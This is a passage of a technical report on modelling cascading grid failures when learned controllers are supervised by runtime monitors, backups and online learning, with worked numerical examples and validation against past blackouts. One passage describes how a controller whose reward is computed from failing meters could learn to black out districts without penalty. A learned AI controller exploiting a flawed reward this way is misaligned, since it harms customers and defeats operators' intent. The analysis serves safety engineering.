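where δ is the miss rate the designer aims for, N is the number of recorded faults used to set the alarm threshold, and D measures how much the faults met in service differ from the recorded ones. D is 0 if the two distributions are the same and 1 if they don't overlap. With δ = 0.05 and 99 recorded faults, the bound is 6% when D is 0 and 46% when D is 0.4. At D = 1 it is above 100% and says nothing. Faults late in a cascade may well be close to that extreme.

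Some monitors have a guarantee that covers only false alarms. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) describes one whose false-alarm rate is guaranteed to stay below a chosen limit, but the evidence that it detects real problems accurately comes from experiments. Such a guarantee doesn't limit the share of dangers that the monitor misses, which is 10% in the example.

The monitor may also fail for the same reason as the controller. If a broken sensor reports 105% loading on a line that carries 160%, neither the controller nor the monitor can detect the danger. *Towards Safe World Models* warns of this problem for filters that share corrupted inputs with the controller they check. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) notes that the parts of a Simplex system may also share power supplies, processors, communication and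 timing. A shared power supply is an obvious concern during a blackout.

Suppose a monitor reacts in time in 95% of dangerous states when its sensors work, but in only 20% when one has failed. If sensor failures affect 40% of the dangerous states in a cascade, the monitor reacts in time in 65% of them, and the probability of failure rises from 0.37 to about 0.55. Separate random draws for the controller's error and the monitor's error would leave out the effect of a sensor failure on both. The simulation should instead model the sensor failure once and feed the same false reading to the controller and the monitor.

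*Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2022) describes a 2021 competition on Grid2Op that measured how well grid agents could recognize their own limits. Agents could send an alarm to a simulated operator when they were unsure. Each alarm used one unit of the operator's attention, which recovered at 1.5 units a day up to a maximum of three. An alarm counted only if it came between 10 minutes and an hour before a blackout, because an operator needs time to study the problem.

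A monitor's miss rate depends on the backup it is meant to trigger. The two best agents each had a blackout in eight of 24 week-long scenarios. One gave a valid alarm before five of these blackouts and the other before four. The best agent's three invalid alarms all came ten minutes before the blackout, which was too late for an operator to act, but an automatic backup might have had time.

Marot and colleagues also tested simple alarm rules on 24 scenarios, each a month long and each ending in failure. One rule sent an alarm when a line was out and another was overloaded. It gave a valid warning in 14 scenarios with an agent that took no action, but in only 10 with an agent that searched for corrective actions. When they added a check on the effects of further line losses, the figures rose to 21 and 13. The more capable agent solved the easy problems and failed for less obvious reasons.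 A modeler should therefore measure the monitor's miss rate with the learned controller it will supervise.

### False alarms

Making the monitor more sensitive lets the backup take over earlier, when more states are recoverable, but it also causes more unnecessary switches. Suppose one disturbance in 100 is dangerous, and a dangerous one always causes a loss of 1,000 MW without a backup. The expected loss is then 10 MW per disturbance. With the imperfect switch from the example, and a backup that sheds 100 MW whenever it succeeds, dangerous disturbances contribute

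0.01 × (0.37 × 1,000 + 0.63 × 100) = 4.3 MW.

The backup therefore saves an average of 5.7 MW per disturbance. If it also sheds 100 MW after each false alarm, a false-alarm rate of 5.7% in the other 99 disturbances cancels that saving. The backup might still be worthwhile because it makes the largest losses rarer.

In the robot experiments, the limit was even lower. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues calculated that if each alarm stops the robot and restarts its task, the highest acceptable false-alarm rate is only 2.0 to 3.3%, even for a detector that recognizes every failure immediately. None of the real monitors they tested reduced the resources needed to complete the tasks compared with never intervening, although most scored well on the usual measures of detection. Restarting a robot's task has very different consequences from cutting off customers, so these percentages don't apply to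 grids.

False alarms can also lead people to disable the protection. According to Hobbs and colleagues, one pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary maneuver by the F-16 system would probably make pilots turn it off. The system's designers also required it not to act if a subsystem it relies on has failed. A grid backup with the same requirement would be unavailable in cascades that damage its sensors, so the simulation needs to include that condition.

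### Delay and switching back

*Physical AI* (2026) states that safe switching needs enough lead time to cover delays in sensing and in the switch itself. In the microgrid tests, the neural network ran on a computer outside the simulator. The round trip took 4.34 milliseconds, longer than the 3.2-millisecond step, so the network's actions arrived one step late. The monitor avoided this delay because it ran inside the simulator. A one-step delay would have used up over a third of the monitor's 9-millisecond margin.

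Average delays can be misleading because the worst case may be much longer. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes a monitor that calculates a vehicle's recoverable region while the vehicle is driving. The calculation took 0.03 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst. The longer delay was harmless with the vehicle's control step of 50 milliseconds, but it would have taken longer than a whole control step in the microgrid.

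*Decentralized Control Barrier Function Filters for Frequency Containment With Inverters* (2026) tested safety filters in simulations of a larger, 39-bus grid, where they adjusted inverter power to keep the frequency within limits. The filters generally worked, but the frequency could still pass its limit if a filter responded too slowly or an inverter reached its maximum power. These filters did not supervise learned controllers, but a model in which the backup responds instantly and has unlimited power would leave out both problems.

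The system model also needs a rule for returning control to the learned controller. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) describes the traditional Simplex design as one in which the backup stays in control permanently. Other designs switch back as soon as the danger has passed, or wait for a separate release condition.

Switching back too soon can cause a loop. Suppose the learned controller lets a line reach 115% and the backup sheds enough load to bring it down to 98%. The monitor then returns control to the learned controller, which restores the load and overloads the line again. Damare and colleagues reduce this risk by keeping the backup in control until h is large enough to stay positive for a set number of steps at its current rate of change. If that number is ten and h changes by 0.01 per step, the backup keeps control until h is at least 0.1.

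A fixed waiting time is simpler. *Taming the Agentic RAN* (2026), on AI programs that manage a mobile phone network, sets a minimum of eight seconds between changes because each change takes about seven seconds to work through the system. A cascade model should use the same rule as the real device. If the model never switches back from the backup but the real device does, the simulation can't show a second failure by the learned controller, and the estimate may be too low. The estimate may instead be too high if the backup sheds more load than the learned controller would.

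### Shields on simulated grids

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, by Gitesh Malik, tests a shielded grid controller that can disconnect one line at a time or do nothing. Before each action, the shield simulates the next step and substitutes "do nothing" if any line would exceed 98% of its limit. Malik forces a line out on a 14-bus grid and runs each controller for 20 episodes of up to 200 steps.

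| Controller | Average steps survived | Average peak loading | Shield interventions per episode |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Learned policy alone | 50 | 121% | 0 |
| Learned policy with shield | 158 | 114% | 23.6 |
| Two-level policy with shield | 200 | 85% | 0.25 |

The shield more than tripled survival, but lines still exceeded their limits, with an average peak of 114%. This is less surprising because the shield's substitute action is to do nothing, which usually leaves an overloaded line overloaded. The shield can stop the policy from making matters worse, but it takes no action to relieve the overload.

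The best controller used a second design, in which a high-level policy proposes changes to the grid's layout. Its shield intervened only once every four episodes, so most of the improvement from 158 to 200 steps probably came from the policy. Malik doesn't report how this policy performed in the outage test without a shield, a result that would have confirmed this or ruled it out.

The results are weak evidence for other reasons too. There were few episodes, the paper has a single author, and its unfinished text still contains a note about replacing the figures. The main text describes a shield that looks for the nearest safe action, while the appendix describes one that does nothing. The tables also omit a controller that never acts, which is an important comparison because most of the available actions remove a line from service. On a larger grid with 118 buses, the learned policy survived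 all 200 steps without a shield, so adding one could not have improved survival in that test.

The microgrid study by Damare and colleagues is the stronger of the two because it has a proof, a detailed power simulator and a backup that engineers already use, but it covers only a single inverter's voltage. Neither study follows a cascade after customers lose power, so neither gives a failure rate that a modeler could use for the later stages of a cascade.

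### When many controllers switch at once

A regional grid might have 20 learned controllers, each with its own monitor and backup. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (2026) notes that when every controller has a local Simplex switch, the safety of the whole system depends on how the controllers interact and is much harder to establish than the safety of one controller.

Suppose each of 20 backups sheds 50 MW as soon as it takes over, and each monitor triggers in 5% of disturbances. If all the monitors respond to the same voltage dip, there is a 5% chance that all the backups take over and shed 1,000 MW within moments. The shared cause makes this far more likely than if the monitors triggered independently, as it does when copies of a network fail together. A sudden drop in demand of that size can raise the frequency enough to trip generators. The simultaneous loss of about 1,500 MW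 of data-center demand in Virginia, mentioned earlier, shows that one fault can cause a drop this large, although it didn't involve learned controllers. There seems to be no published case of learned grid controllers all switching to their backups at once.

A proof that one backup is safe may not hold when several controllers switch to their backups. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) derives each component's switching rule from assumptions about its surroundings. For example, a backup in one district might be safe only while neighboring districts draw roughly their usual power. If the neighbors also switch, that assumption can fail, and the proof then no longer applies. The simulation should check each backup's assumptions at every step and stop treating the backup as verified once any of them fails.

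Switching back to the learned controllers can disturb the system a second time. If all 20 backups wait the same ten minutes before returning control, the learned controllers may restore 1,000 MW of demand at once. Random differences in the waiting times would spread out the restoration, but the model should include them only if the real devices have them.

A modeler can test for these effects by starting a simulation with every line in service and forcing all the backups to take over at once. If this overloads a line or trips a generator, simultaneous switching can start a cascade by itself and belongs in the list of contingencies, alongside the loss of lines and generators.

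## Controllers that go on learning during a disruption

The methods described so far assume that a controller's weights stay fixed throughout a disruption. If the controller keeps learning during the disruption, its policy two hours later may differ from the one the modeler copied, imitated or bounded. Learning could help the controller cope with unfamiliar states, but it could also remove behavior that engineers tested before installation.

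### How fast the policy changes

Some controllers update their weights at every control step, which researchers call online learning. With five-minute steps, such a controller makes about six updates in a half-hour cascade, so it responds to the last failure with a different policy than it used for the first.

Meta-learning prepares a controller to adapt from a few observations or trial runs. Training covers many versions of the grid and rewards the policy for how well it performs after a short adaptation to each. Adaptation may still be slower than a cascade. The energy-storage controller in *Meta-RL with Shared Representations Enables Fast Adaptation in Energy Systems* (2026) had developed about five distinct charging cycles after 15 updates. A grid controller that updated every five minutes would need 75 minutes to make 15 updates.

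An operator can also retrain the controller and install the new version within hours or days. The policy then stays fixed during most cascades but may change before repair crews finish.

*Learning and Fast Adaptation for Grid Emergency Control* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) applies meta-learning to a simulated 300-bus grid. After a short circuit, stalled air-conditioner motors can keep the voltage low for several seconds. The controller acts every 0.1 seconds, shedding load at up to 46 buses to restore the voltage. Its network receives 200 measurements and a latent vector, a short list of numbers that encodes the grid's condition. The network is trained a day ahead on four patterns of demand and generation and 18 faults. Between five minutes and an hour before operation, an optimizer searches for the latent vector that works best on a forecast of the grid, while the network's weights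 stay fixed.

Huang and colleagues report that their method outperformed both a standard learned policy and model predictive control, which recalculates a plan at every step. Their tests included power flows, equipment settings and faults that were absent from training. However, each test event lasts only eight seconds, so all adaptation happens before the fault. If a line that the forecast assumed would be in service trips, the latent vector describes the wrong grid until the next search. A system model that assumes instant adaptation to every outage will probably underestimate cascading failures.

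### Two networks that learn at every step

*Adversarial Resilience Learning* (Fischer, Memmen and colleagues, 2018) describes an early simulation of online learning on a power grid. Two neural networks compete on a small grid with four generators, six transformers and six loads. The attacker controls the tap changers, which adjust the transformers' voltage, and the defender controls the generators and loads. The attacker earns a reward when the average voltage is more than 5% from normal, and the defender's reward is the reverse. The networks take turns, and the program recalculates the grid between turns. After each turn, a learning algorithm changes the weights of the network that just acted.

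By about step 2,000 of the run Fischer and colleagues describe, the attacker had pushed voltages more than 5% above normal. They report no run with fixed weights, so it is unclear whether learning during the run helped either side. The defender also always acted second, which may have affected the result. In earlier tests without a defender, the attacker earned little reward for a long time, but with a defender present it improved from the start. Fischer and colleagues could not explain the difference. If it is real, testing a learning controller alone may not show how it would develop in a region with other learning controllers.

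### How a failed sensor can change the policy

The load-shedding policy from the earlier examples sheds a fraction k·max(0, ρ − 0.9) of the load, with k = 2. Suppose the controller now learns by adjusting k, using a rule invented for this example. If a cut lowers the line's reading, the controller doubles k, up to a maximum of 2. If the reading stays the same, it halves k, because the reward includes a penalty for the lost load and no offsetting benefit.

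The line's sensor fails when the loading is 100%, and the controller's software keeps repeating that value. A neighboring line then trips, which raises the actual loading to 160%. As before, current falls in proportion to load, and the line trips if it is still overloaded after three actions.

| Action | Fixed policy: load shed | Actual loading | Learning policy: k | Load shed | Actual loading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
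| 1 | 20% | 128% | 2 | 20% | 128% |
| 2 | 20% | 102% | 1 | 10% | 115% |
| 3 | 20% | 82% | 0.5 | 5% | 109% |

The fixed policy keeps the line from tripping despite the wrong reading. In the learning policy's data, three cuts appear to have no effect, so the policy sheds less load each time, and the line trips.

The trip then changes the data for the next update. Suppose the power moves to a line with a working sensor and loads it to 110%, a level that occurred in training. The original policy would shed 40% of the load and lower the loading to 66%. With k now at 0.25, the controller sheds only 5% and leaves the line at about 105%. This time the sensor shows that the cut helped, so k doubles, and the next cut lowers the loading to 97%. Accurate data have started to correct the policy, but the grid has already lost a line. A system model with a fixed copy of the policy would show no line lost.

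### What the simulation has to include

To reproduce this loop, the modeler needs the controller's update rule. For a neural network, the rule includes the size of each update, the number of records each update uses and any random choices.

The learning algorithm, like the policy, should receive only the measurements that are still available during the disruption. If it receives the simulator's true values instead, it learns from better data than the real device would have.

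The simulation also needs to calculate the reward from the measurements a device would have in service, whereas a training simulator can use the complete state of the grid. If the reward counts unserved demand reported by customers' meters, and the meters stop reporting when they lose power, blacking out a district may carry no penalty. The controller could then learn to shed too much load.

Even a reward calculated from perfect data may not suit a new situation. In *Continual Reinforcement Learning for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Nolle, Cusack and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated car to park. Their reward function worked for perpendicular and diagonal parking but failed for parallel parking, so they had to change it.

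If an operator retrains the controller, the model needs to include when data collection ends, how long training and approval take, and which devices receive the new version. Suppose the operator collects data until hour 6, a crew restores the failed line at hour 12, and the new version enters service at hour 18. The new version then controls a grid with the line restored, but its training data predate the repair. If every device receives the new version at once, they all acquire any new weakness it has. A verified backup can limit the harm from a bad release.

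### What adaptation can gain

In *Toward Adaptive Grid Resilience*, Abdeen, Gill and Jin (2026) used meta-learning to restore power on a 13-bus local grid cut off from the main network. The controller had six hours to reconnect 15 critical loads using a battery, solar panels, a wind turbine and a small fuel-powered generator. The table shows averages over 15 scenarios.

| Method | Outage per load | Load restored |
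| --- | --- | --- |
| New meta-learning method | 135 minutes | 96% |
| Model predictive control | 185 minutes | 82% |
| MAML, an older meta-learning method | 204 minutes | 44% |
| Policy carried over from the previous task | 230 minutes | 68% |

The new method needed two to four trial runs to adapt, compared with 15 to 20 for ordinary reinforcement learning. Each trial covers a whole six-hour restoration, so an operator would have to run them in a simulator beforehand. The table doesn't isolate the benefit of adapting, because it has no row for the new policy before adaptation. The tests varied demand, renewable output and forecast errors, but the network's layout stayed fixed during each restoration. They therefore provide evidence about how long customers stay without power, but little about whether adaptation can stop lines from failing.

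Abdeen and colleagues report results for six tasks that were absent from training. In all six, MAML and a method that trained first on simpler tasks both finished with lower rewards than a policy trained from scratch, while the new method finished with higher rewards. The new method's initial reward was 69 points lower in one task, and the carried-over policy's was more than 250 points lower in three.

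Poor control early in adaptation matters more in a cascade than in an ordinary learning task. *Stochastic Dynamic Power Dispatch with High Generalization and Few-Shot Adaption* (2024) describes a controller that schedules generators and adapts to sudden changes in generation or demand. While the controller was first adapting, the unit that balances supply and demand exceeded its limits. The controller found a workable schedule within one further round of interaction, but on a real grid, protection might disconnect the overloaded unit before then. A system model that includes only the adapted policy would omit this risk.

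### What adaptation can erase

Training a network on new data can overwrite what it learned before, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. Nolle, Dusparic and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured it by training parking controllers on four kinds of space in turn. With PPO, the most successful algorithm on the smallest grid in RL2Grid, the success rate on earlier tasks had fallen by an average of 90 percentage points by the end. They then added elastic weight consolidation, which penalizes changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks:

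total loss = loss on new task + penalty strength × sum of (importance × change in weight²).

The best setting still left a fall of 76 points. When the four tasks alternated at random, each algorithm did about as well as when it trained on one task alone. The networks could therefore learn all four skills, and the forgetting came from training on the tasks one after another.

SAC, an algorithm that reuses stored records, kept its first skill until new records began to replace the old ones in its store of one million. A similar store could help a grid controller keep its existing skills, but would slow its adaptation. At one record every five minutes, a million records cover about nine and a half years. A six-hour disruption adds 72, so if updates draw records at random, only about one in 14,000 of the records drawn comes from the disruption. The modeler needs to know whether the controller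 gives recent records more weight, because this affects how much it learns and forgets.

Repairing the grid changes its state again, which can reveal what a controller has forgotten. In *Green Resilience of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025), an online-learning system's performance dropped at every switch between disrupted and normal data, and the drops became worse over time. In *On the Design of Safe Continual RL Methods*, Coursey, Quinones-Grueiro and Biswas (2025) removed legs from simulated running robots and later restored them. An algorithm designed to keep the robots under a speed limit mostly did so, but forgot much of what it had learned about running. PPO with elastic weight consolidation forgot less but did not keep the undamaged robot under the limit. Adding a penalty for speeding gave a compromise between remembering how to run and keeping to the limit.

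These algorithms had access to the time of the damage, which a grid controller with failed sensors might not have. Coursey and colleagues also observed that a single policy could handle milder changes, such as different friction. A controller trained in advance on many scenarios may therefore not need to keep learning during small outages.

Forgetting may also affect the restoration controller, which learns through evolution strategies. This method tries random changes to the weights and moves toward the better ones. *Continual Evolution Strategies in Control Tasks* (Carta, 2026) reports severe forgetting with a basic version of the method on simulated walking tasks, and less forgetting when training reused old data.

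None of these measurements of forgetting comes from a power grid. *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the relationship between forgetting and task similarity has yet to be quantified for reinforcement learning, so a modeler cannot calculate how much a controller will forget from the number of failed lines. The modeler can instead measure the forgetting directly by saving the controller's weights after a simulated disruption and repeating the original acceptance tests with those weights.

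### Copies, surrogates and envelopes after an update

An embedded copy of the controller is out of date after the first update. The simulation then overestimates the cascade if learning would have helped, and underestimates it if learning would have done harm. To keep the copy current, the modeler has to embed the learning algorithm and its stored data as well, and give every simulated cascade its own weights. This can take a lot of computing time. Training took Abdeen and colleagues about 25 minutes per task on the 13-bus grid, and a retraining of that length in each of the 60,000 runs mentioned earlier would take 25,000 hours in total. A faster approach is to simulate learning in a few hundred disruptions, save the resulting policies and use them as a policy ensemble.

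A surrogate keeps imitating the version of the network that supplied its training data, so its measured agreement with the network applies only to that version. The modeler can refit the surrogate after each update, but only with access to the updated network.

The problem is easier when a controller adapts by changing only a latent vector, a short list of numbers. The controller that Huang and colleagues built works this way, and its network treats the vector as part of the observation. A modeler can therefore fit one surrogate that takes the vector as an extra input. An envelope can also cover every possible adaptation if the analysis includes the vector's full permitted range.

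### Bounds over a range of weights

An envelope that covers every set of weights the controller might reach is simple to calculate for a linear policy, which multiplies each input oᵢ by a weight wᵢ and adds the results. Let the size of a list of numbers, written ‖·‖, be the square root of the sum of their squares. If the weights change by Δw, with ‖Δw‖ at most δ, then the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

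|change in action| = |Δw₁o₁ + … + Δwₙoₙ| ≤ ‖Δw‖ × ‖o‖ ≤ δ‖o‖.

Suppose the inputs are the loadings of 20 lines, and δ is 0.02. If every line is at 50%, the observation has size 2.24, and the update can change the share of load shed by at most 4.5 percentage points. If every line is at 120%, the size is 5.37 and the limit is 10.7 points. The same update can therefore have a larger effect during a cascade. These limits add up over successive updates, so after ten updates of this size the limit at 120% is 107 points, which no longer restricts the share at all. Limiting only the size of each update gives little protection, so the software should also limit the total distance from the tested weights.

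For a neural network, the modeler can use intervals for the weights as well as the inputs. The small network in the section on reachable sets computed u = max(0, x) − max(0, x − 0.5) and removed a flow of at most 0.5 for overloads between 0 and 1. If the weights on its two terms can each change by 10%, the largest possible value is 1.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.65. A 10% change in the weights raises the upper limit by 30% because the first weight can rise while the second falls, and both changes increase u.

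Bounds can also restrict the learning itself. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that searches for a large region of weights in which a network provably still meets a requirement on an earlier task. If an update would take the weights outside this region, the method moves them back inside. This works with any training data or learning algorithm. To protect several earlier tasks, the weights must stay where their regions overlap.

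The method has been tested on image and text classifiers, and its guarantee covers average performance on data similar to the earlier task's. This guarantee would not limit a grid controller's action in an off-distribution state. To do that, the requirement would have to bound the action in every state in a specified set, including the outages and loadings of a cascade. A small region of permitted weights would give a tighter envelope, but it could also prevent the large changes a controller might need on a badly damaged grid.

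## Checking the simulation when no data from extreme states exist

A modeler who embeds, imitates or bounds a controller gets a cascade estimate, but there seems to be no record of a real cascade involving learned controllers to compare it with. The modeler can still test parts of the simulation separately and find out which assumptions the estimate depends on.

### Three things to check

The controller model can be wrong, for example because a surrogate acts differently from the network it replaces. The physical model can be wrong about how power, voltage and equipment respond. Even if both models are accurate in the states where they were tested, together they can produce a wrong cascade by driving each other into untested states.

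A modeler who can query the network can easily collect data on the controller. However, the modeler does not know which inputs the network would receive late in a cascade, because those inputs come from the physical model.

Recorded disturbances provide data for checking the physical model. The Bonneville Power Administration, a utility in the northwestern United States, has installed recorders at power plants since 1996. BPA (2016) describes how its engineers feed the recorded voltage and frequency into a model of the plant, then compare the model's power output with the plant's. According to NASPI (2013), a North American program for synchronized grid measurements, generator tests that began in the western grid in 1996 exposed serious errors, and the vast majority of models needed revision. Some had the wrong structure and others the wrong control settings.

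These tests cover single components. *System Dynamic Model Validation using Real-Time Models and PMU Data* (Shetye, Jang and Overbye, 2018) notes that few papers validate the model of a whole system. When WECC compared its western grid model with a recorded event, the simulated frequency matched well, but the power on major transmission paths and the responses of individual generators matched less well. For simulating a cascade of overloads, the match in power matters more than the match in frequency, because a cascade depends on the power in individual lines. The event was also mild, with frequency on the 60 Hz grid falling only to 59.72 Hz.

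The only field data on the interaction are records of past outages and blackouts. Those events involved relays, conventional controls and human operators, so the records can test a cascade model of the old grid but not the effect of adding a learned controller.

### How blackout modelers use scarce data

*Benchmarking and Validation of Cascading Failure Analysis Tools* (2016), by Bialek, Ciapessoni, Cirio and other members of an IEEE working group, reviews how modelers test cascade simulators. It distinguishes verification, which checks that a program solves its equations correctly, from validation, which checks that its answers are right.

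Bialek and colleagues consider it too strict to require a simulation to reproduce a real blackout exactly. A cascade passes many thresholds at which a line either trips or stays in service, and one different trip can change the rest of the cascade. Even the real grid may respond differently to similar disturbances on successive days.

Engineers have reconstructed individual blackouts. One team simulated the western blackout of August 10, 1996, which cut off 30,390 MW of demand and 7.5 million customers. It had to change the component models substantially before the simulation matched the recordings. Such reconstructions can explain one event and expose faulty models, but Bialek and colleagues doubt that tuning models to one blackout consistently improves decisions about other cascades.

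The alternative is to compare statistics, such as the distribution of blackout sizes or the propagation ratio λ. Historical blackout sizes have a heavy tail, meaning that very large blackouts are more common than conventional risk methods predict. A simulator that does not produce a heavy tail is not valid for long cascades, but producing one does not show that a simulator is valid, because many wrong models could also do so.

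Blackout data also accumulate slowly. Bialek and colleagues count about 13 North American blackouts a year above roughly 300 MW. Suppose learned controllers raised that rate by 20%, to 15.6 a year. If blackouts were independent and the old rate were known exactly, it would take nearly eight years for the excess to reach twice the random variation. By then the operators would probably have retrained the controllers several times.

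### The OPA model and the western grid

The blackout model OPA has been compared with real data more thoroughly than most. On each simulated day, it disconnects lines at random, recalculates the power flows and adjusts generation and demand. Lines that became overloaded then fail with a fixed probability, and the model repeats the recalculation and adjustment until no more fail. Over simulated years, demand grows and engineers strengthen the lines involved in blackouts.

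Carreras, Reynolds-Barredo and colleagues, in *Validating the OPA cascading blackout model on a 19402 bus transmission network* (2019), compared OPA with blackout sizes from the western United States and with 8,864 line outages that one utility there had recorded over ten years. They assumed that this utility was representative of the region. They chose OPA's parameters on a 1,553-bus model of the grid, then scaled the outage probabilities to a 2,504-bus model. Both models agreed well with the records on lost load, number of line outages and λ, although the paper shows this with plotted curves and gives no single measure of fit.

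The same scaling failed "fairly badly" on a 19,402-bus model, where 56% of the lines belonged to tree-like branches, compared with 11% and 19% in the smaller models. The agreement returned when Carreras and colleagues collapsed these branches into single buses. It also returned when they kept the branches but divided the failure probability of overloaded lines there by ten.

The reduction has a physical rationale, because every line failure in a tree-like branch cuts off customers, so OPA strengthens those lines more often than lines in a mesh. But Carreras and colleagues adjusted the probability until the output fitted the records, so the final match is only partly a test of the model. The failure at 19,402 buses is more useful to other modelers, because it shows that a model with a good fit can fail when they add detail to the same grid.

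Several parameter sets also matched the records reasonably well on the smallest model. These sets could lead to different predictions once a learned controller changed how the grid responds to overloads, and the historical records would not show which was right.

### Two simulators and the same outages

Without records, a modeler can compare simulators with each other. Bialek and colleagues describe a comparison of a fast risk-assessment tool with a detailed dynamic model on the Italian grid. The two predicted similar line outages in the early stages, when slow overloads dominated, but not in the later ones.

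*Modeling Cascading Failures in Power Systems* (Cotilla-Sanchez, 2024) measured how much two simulators disagreed on a test grid with 120 lines. Dcsimsep calculates a settled state after each trip, while COSMIC also follows the generators' speeds and the voltages as they change. Both simulated all 7,140 possible double line outages and 7,140 random triple outages.

For each cascade, he divided the number of later failures that occurred in both simulators by the number that occurred in either. If each simulator trips four lines and two are the same, the agreement is 2/6, or 0.33. The last column below converts the averages into a shared fraction, assuming that both simulators produce the same number of failures.

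| Initial outages | Cascades compared | Average agreement | Shared fraction of each simulator's failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two lines | 26 | 0.56 | 72% |
| Three lines | 77 | 0.17 | 29% |
| All | 103 | 0.27 | 42% |

Adding one initial outage reduced the agreement by more than two-thirds. The two programs come from related code, and Cotilla-Sanchez aligned their overload relays, so results from unrelated simulators might agree less.

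The simulators' distributions matched much better than their individual cascades did. The number of lines lost was distributed very similarly in both simulators for medium-sized cascades. The distributions of lost demand were similar for small blackouts but diverged for medium and large ones. Two simulators can therefore produce nearly the same distribution while differing on which lines fail after a given outage. Suppose two models each predict 90 small and 10 large cascades from the same 100 contingencies. Their size distributions match even if the large cascades follow entirely different contingencies in each model.

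A match in the overall distribution doesn't show that the simulated controller received the same observations a real one would. This matters because a learned controller's action depends on the particular state.

Despite their disagreement, the two simulators ranked mostly the same lines as the most frequent participants in cascades, with four of the top five later failures in common. A modeler could trust such a ranking more than a predicted sequence.

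### The Iberian blackout as a test

On April 28, 2025, continental Spain and Portugal lost power completely. The trade publication Digital Substation gives the lost load as 25,638 MW in Spain and 5,900 MW in Portugal. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), from the association of European transmission operators, establishes the following sequence:

| Time | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 12:32:57 | 355 MW of generation disconnects in Granada |
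| 12:33:16 | 727 MW disconnects in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 MW disconnects in five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Frequency falls, and the peninsula loses synchronism with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | All alternating-current lines to France and Morocco have disconnected |

The cause was high voltage. Generators can hold voltage down by absorbing reactive power. When they disconnect, this absorption stops and voltage rises, which can disconnect more generators. Many Spanish wind and solar plants kept reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output, so they did not adjust it when voltage changed. Some conventional plants also gave less voltage support than the rules required. Operators switched shunt reactors, which lower voltage, by hand, and only about 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected at 12:32.

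The safety margin was also small. Spain's upper voltage limit on its 400 kV network was 435 kV, and according to Meyer-Tien's *Entsoe presents final report for Iberia power outage*, generators were allowed to disconnect at 435 or 440 kV. The outcome can depend sharply on such thresholds. In an invented example, six plants disconnect at 435, 436, 437, 438, 439 and 440 kV, and the voltage reaches 435 kV. If each disconnection raises the voltage by 1.2 kV, all six disconnect. If each raises it by 0.9 kV, the voltage stops at 435.9 kV and only the first plant disconnects.

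Automatic load shedding operated in both countries but could not stop the collapse. ENTSO-E explains that voltage rises when lines carry less power. Shedding load reduces the power in many lines, so it may have raised the voltage further, although this is an inference from the mechanism.

The next table compares cascade models with this sequence.

| Model | Treatment of voltage | Generator trips on high voltage |
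| --- | --- | --- |
| OPA | Ignores voltage changes | No |
| The 2005 hidden-failure model | Ignores voltage changes | No |
| dcsimsep | Ignores voltage changes | No |
| COSMIC | Calculates voltages over time | Not among the listed relays |

None of the first three could have produced the Iberian cascade, however many runs a modeler made. COSMIC includes low-voltage relays, and a modeler could add high-voltage trips because COSMIC's equations already include voltage. But its generators are conventional machines, so the modeler would also have to add wind and solar plants with a fixed reactive ratio. TRELSS, another tool in the IEEE review, calculates settled voltages and models voltage problems, but the review doesn't mention generator trips on high voltage.

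Comparing the simulation with earlier blackouts would probably not have exposed the gap. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) describes that day's blackout as the first in Continental Europe's connected grid to involve a series of generator disconnections with rising voltage. In April 2026, Balkan Green Energy News reported that ENTSO-E had also attributed a blackout in North Macedonia to overvoltage.

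ENTSO-E found that many generators' protection settings diverged from the requirements or did not suit the system's needs, so a model built from the rulebook would have used the wrong thresholds even if its equations were right. Data on the smallest solar units came from a single inverter company. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* reports that investigators had trouble getting good data from several Spanish distributors and generating companies, and that some data were still missing when the investigators finished their factual report.

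Learned controllers were not part of ENTSO-E's account, but the event shows what one might have faced. The last line disconnection came 24 seconds after the first listed trip. A controller that acts every five minutes, as in Grid2Op, would have had about an 8% chance of acting in that time. Huang and colleagues' emergency controller acts every 0.1 seconds, but it learned to shed load when voltage is too low. Shedding load in this event could have pushed the voltage higher.

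### When the physical model is also a neural network

Power-flow calculations take much of the time in a large study, so a modeler may want to replace the solver with a trained neural network. The system model then contains two neural networks, the controller and the solver's replacement, that a cascade can push outside their training data.

Sanghi, Bhagavathula and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Neural AC Power Flow*, trained three kinds of graph network on grids with 30, 57 and 118 buses, then tested them on a 500-bus grid without retraining. They put each predicted state into the power-flow equations and calculated the power left unbalanced at every bus. In one case, the imbalance averaged 17 but reached 775 at the worst bus, about 45 times the average. A cascade may depend on whether one line or generator trips, so an average can hide a local error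 that changes the outcome.

Penalizing unbalanced power during training improved two of the three designs. Randomly changing the lines' electrical properties reduced one design's average imbalance by up to 54.6%, and the best version of that design had almost the same worst-bus error as a network trained on the 500-bus grid. Training on all three small grids together worked about as well as training on the 118-bus grid alone, and generally worked less well than training on the target grid.

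The remedy most relevant to cascades was removing two more random lines or generators from each training case. This did not reliably help and sometimes made two of the designs worse. Sanghi and colleagues did not check whether the altered grids had a workable state, and they suggest that some did not.

These errors may overstate the problem in a cascade, because a cascade normally stays on one grid. Sanghi and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark in which training on single outages improved predictions for double outages on grids of the same size. But neither result covers a sequence as long as ten outages.

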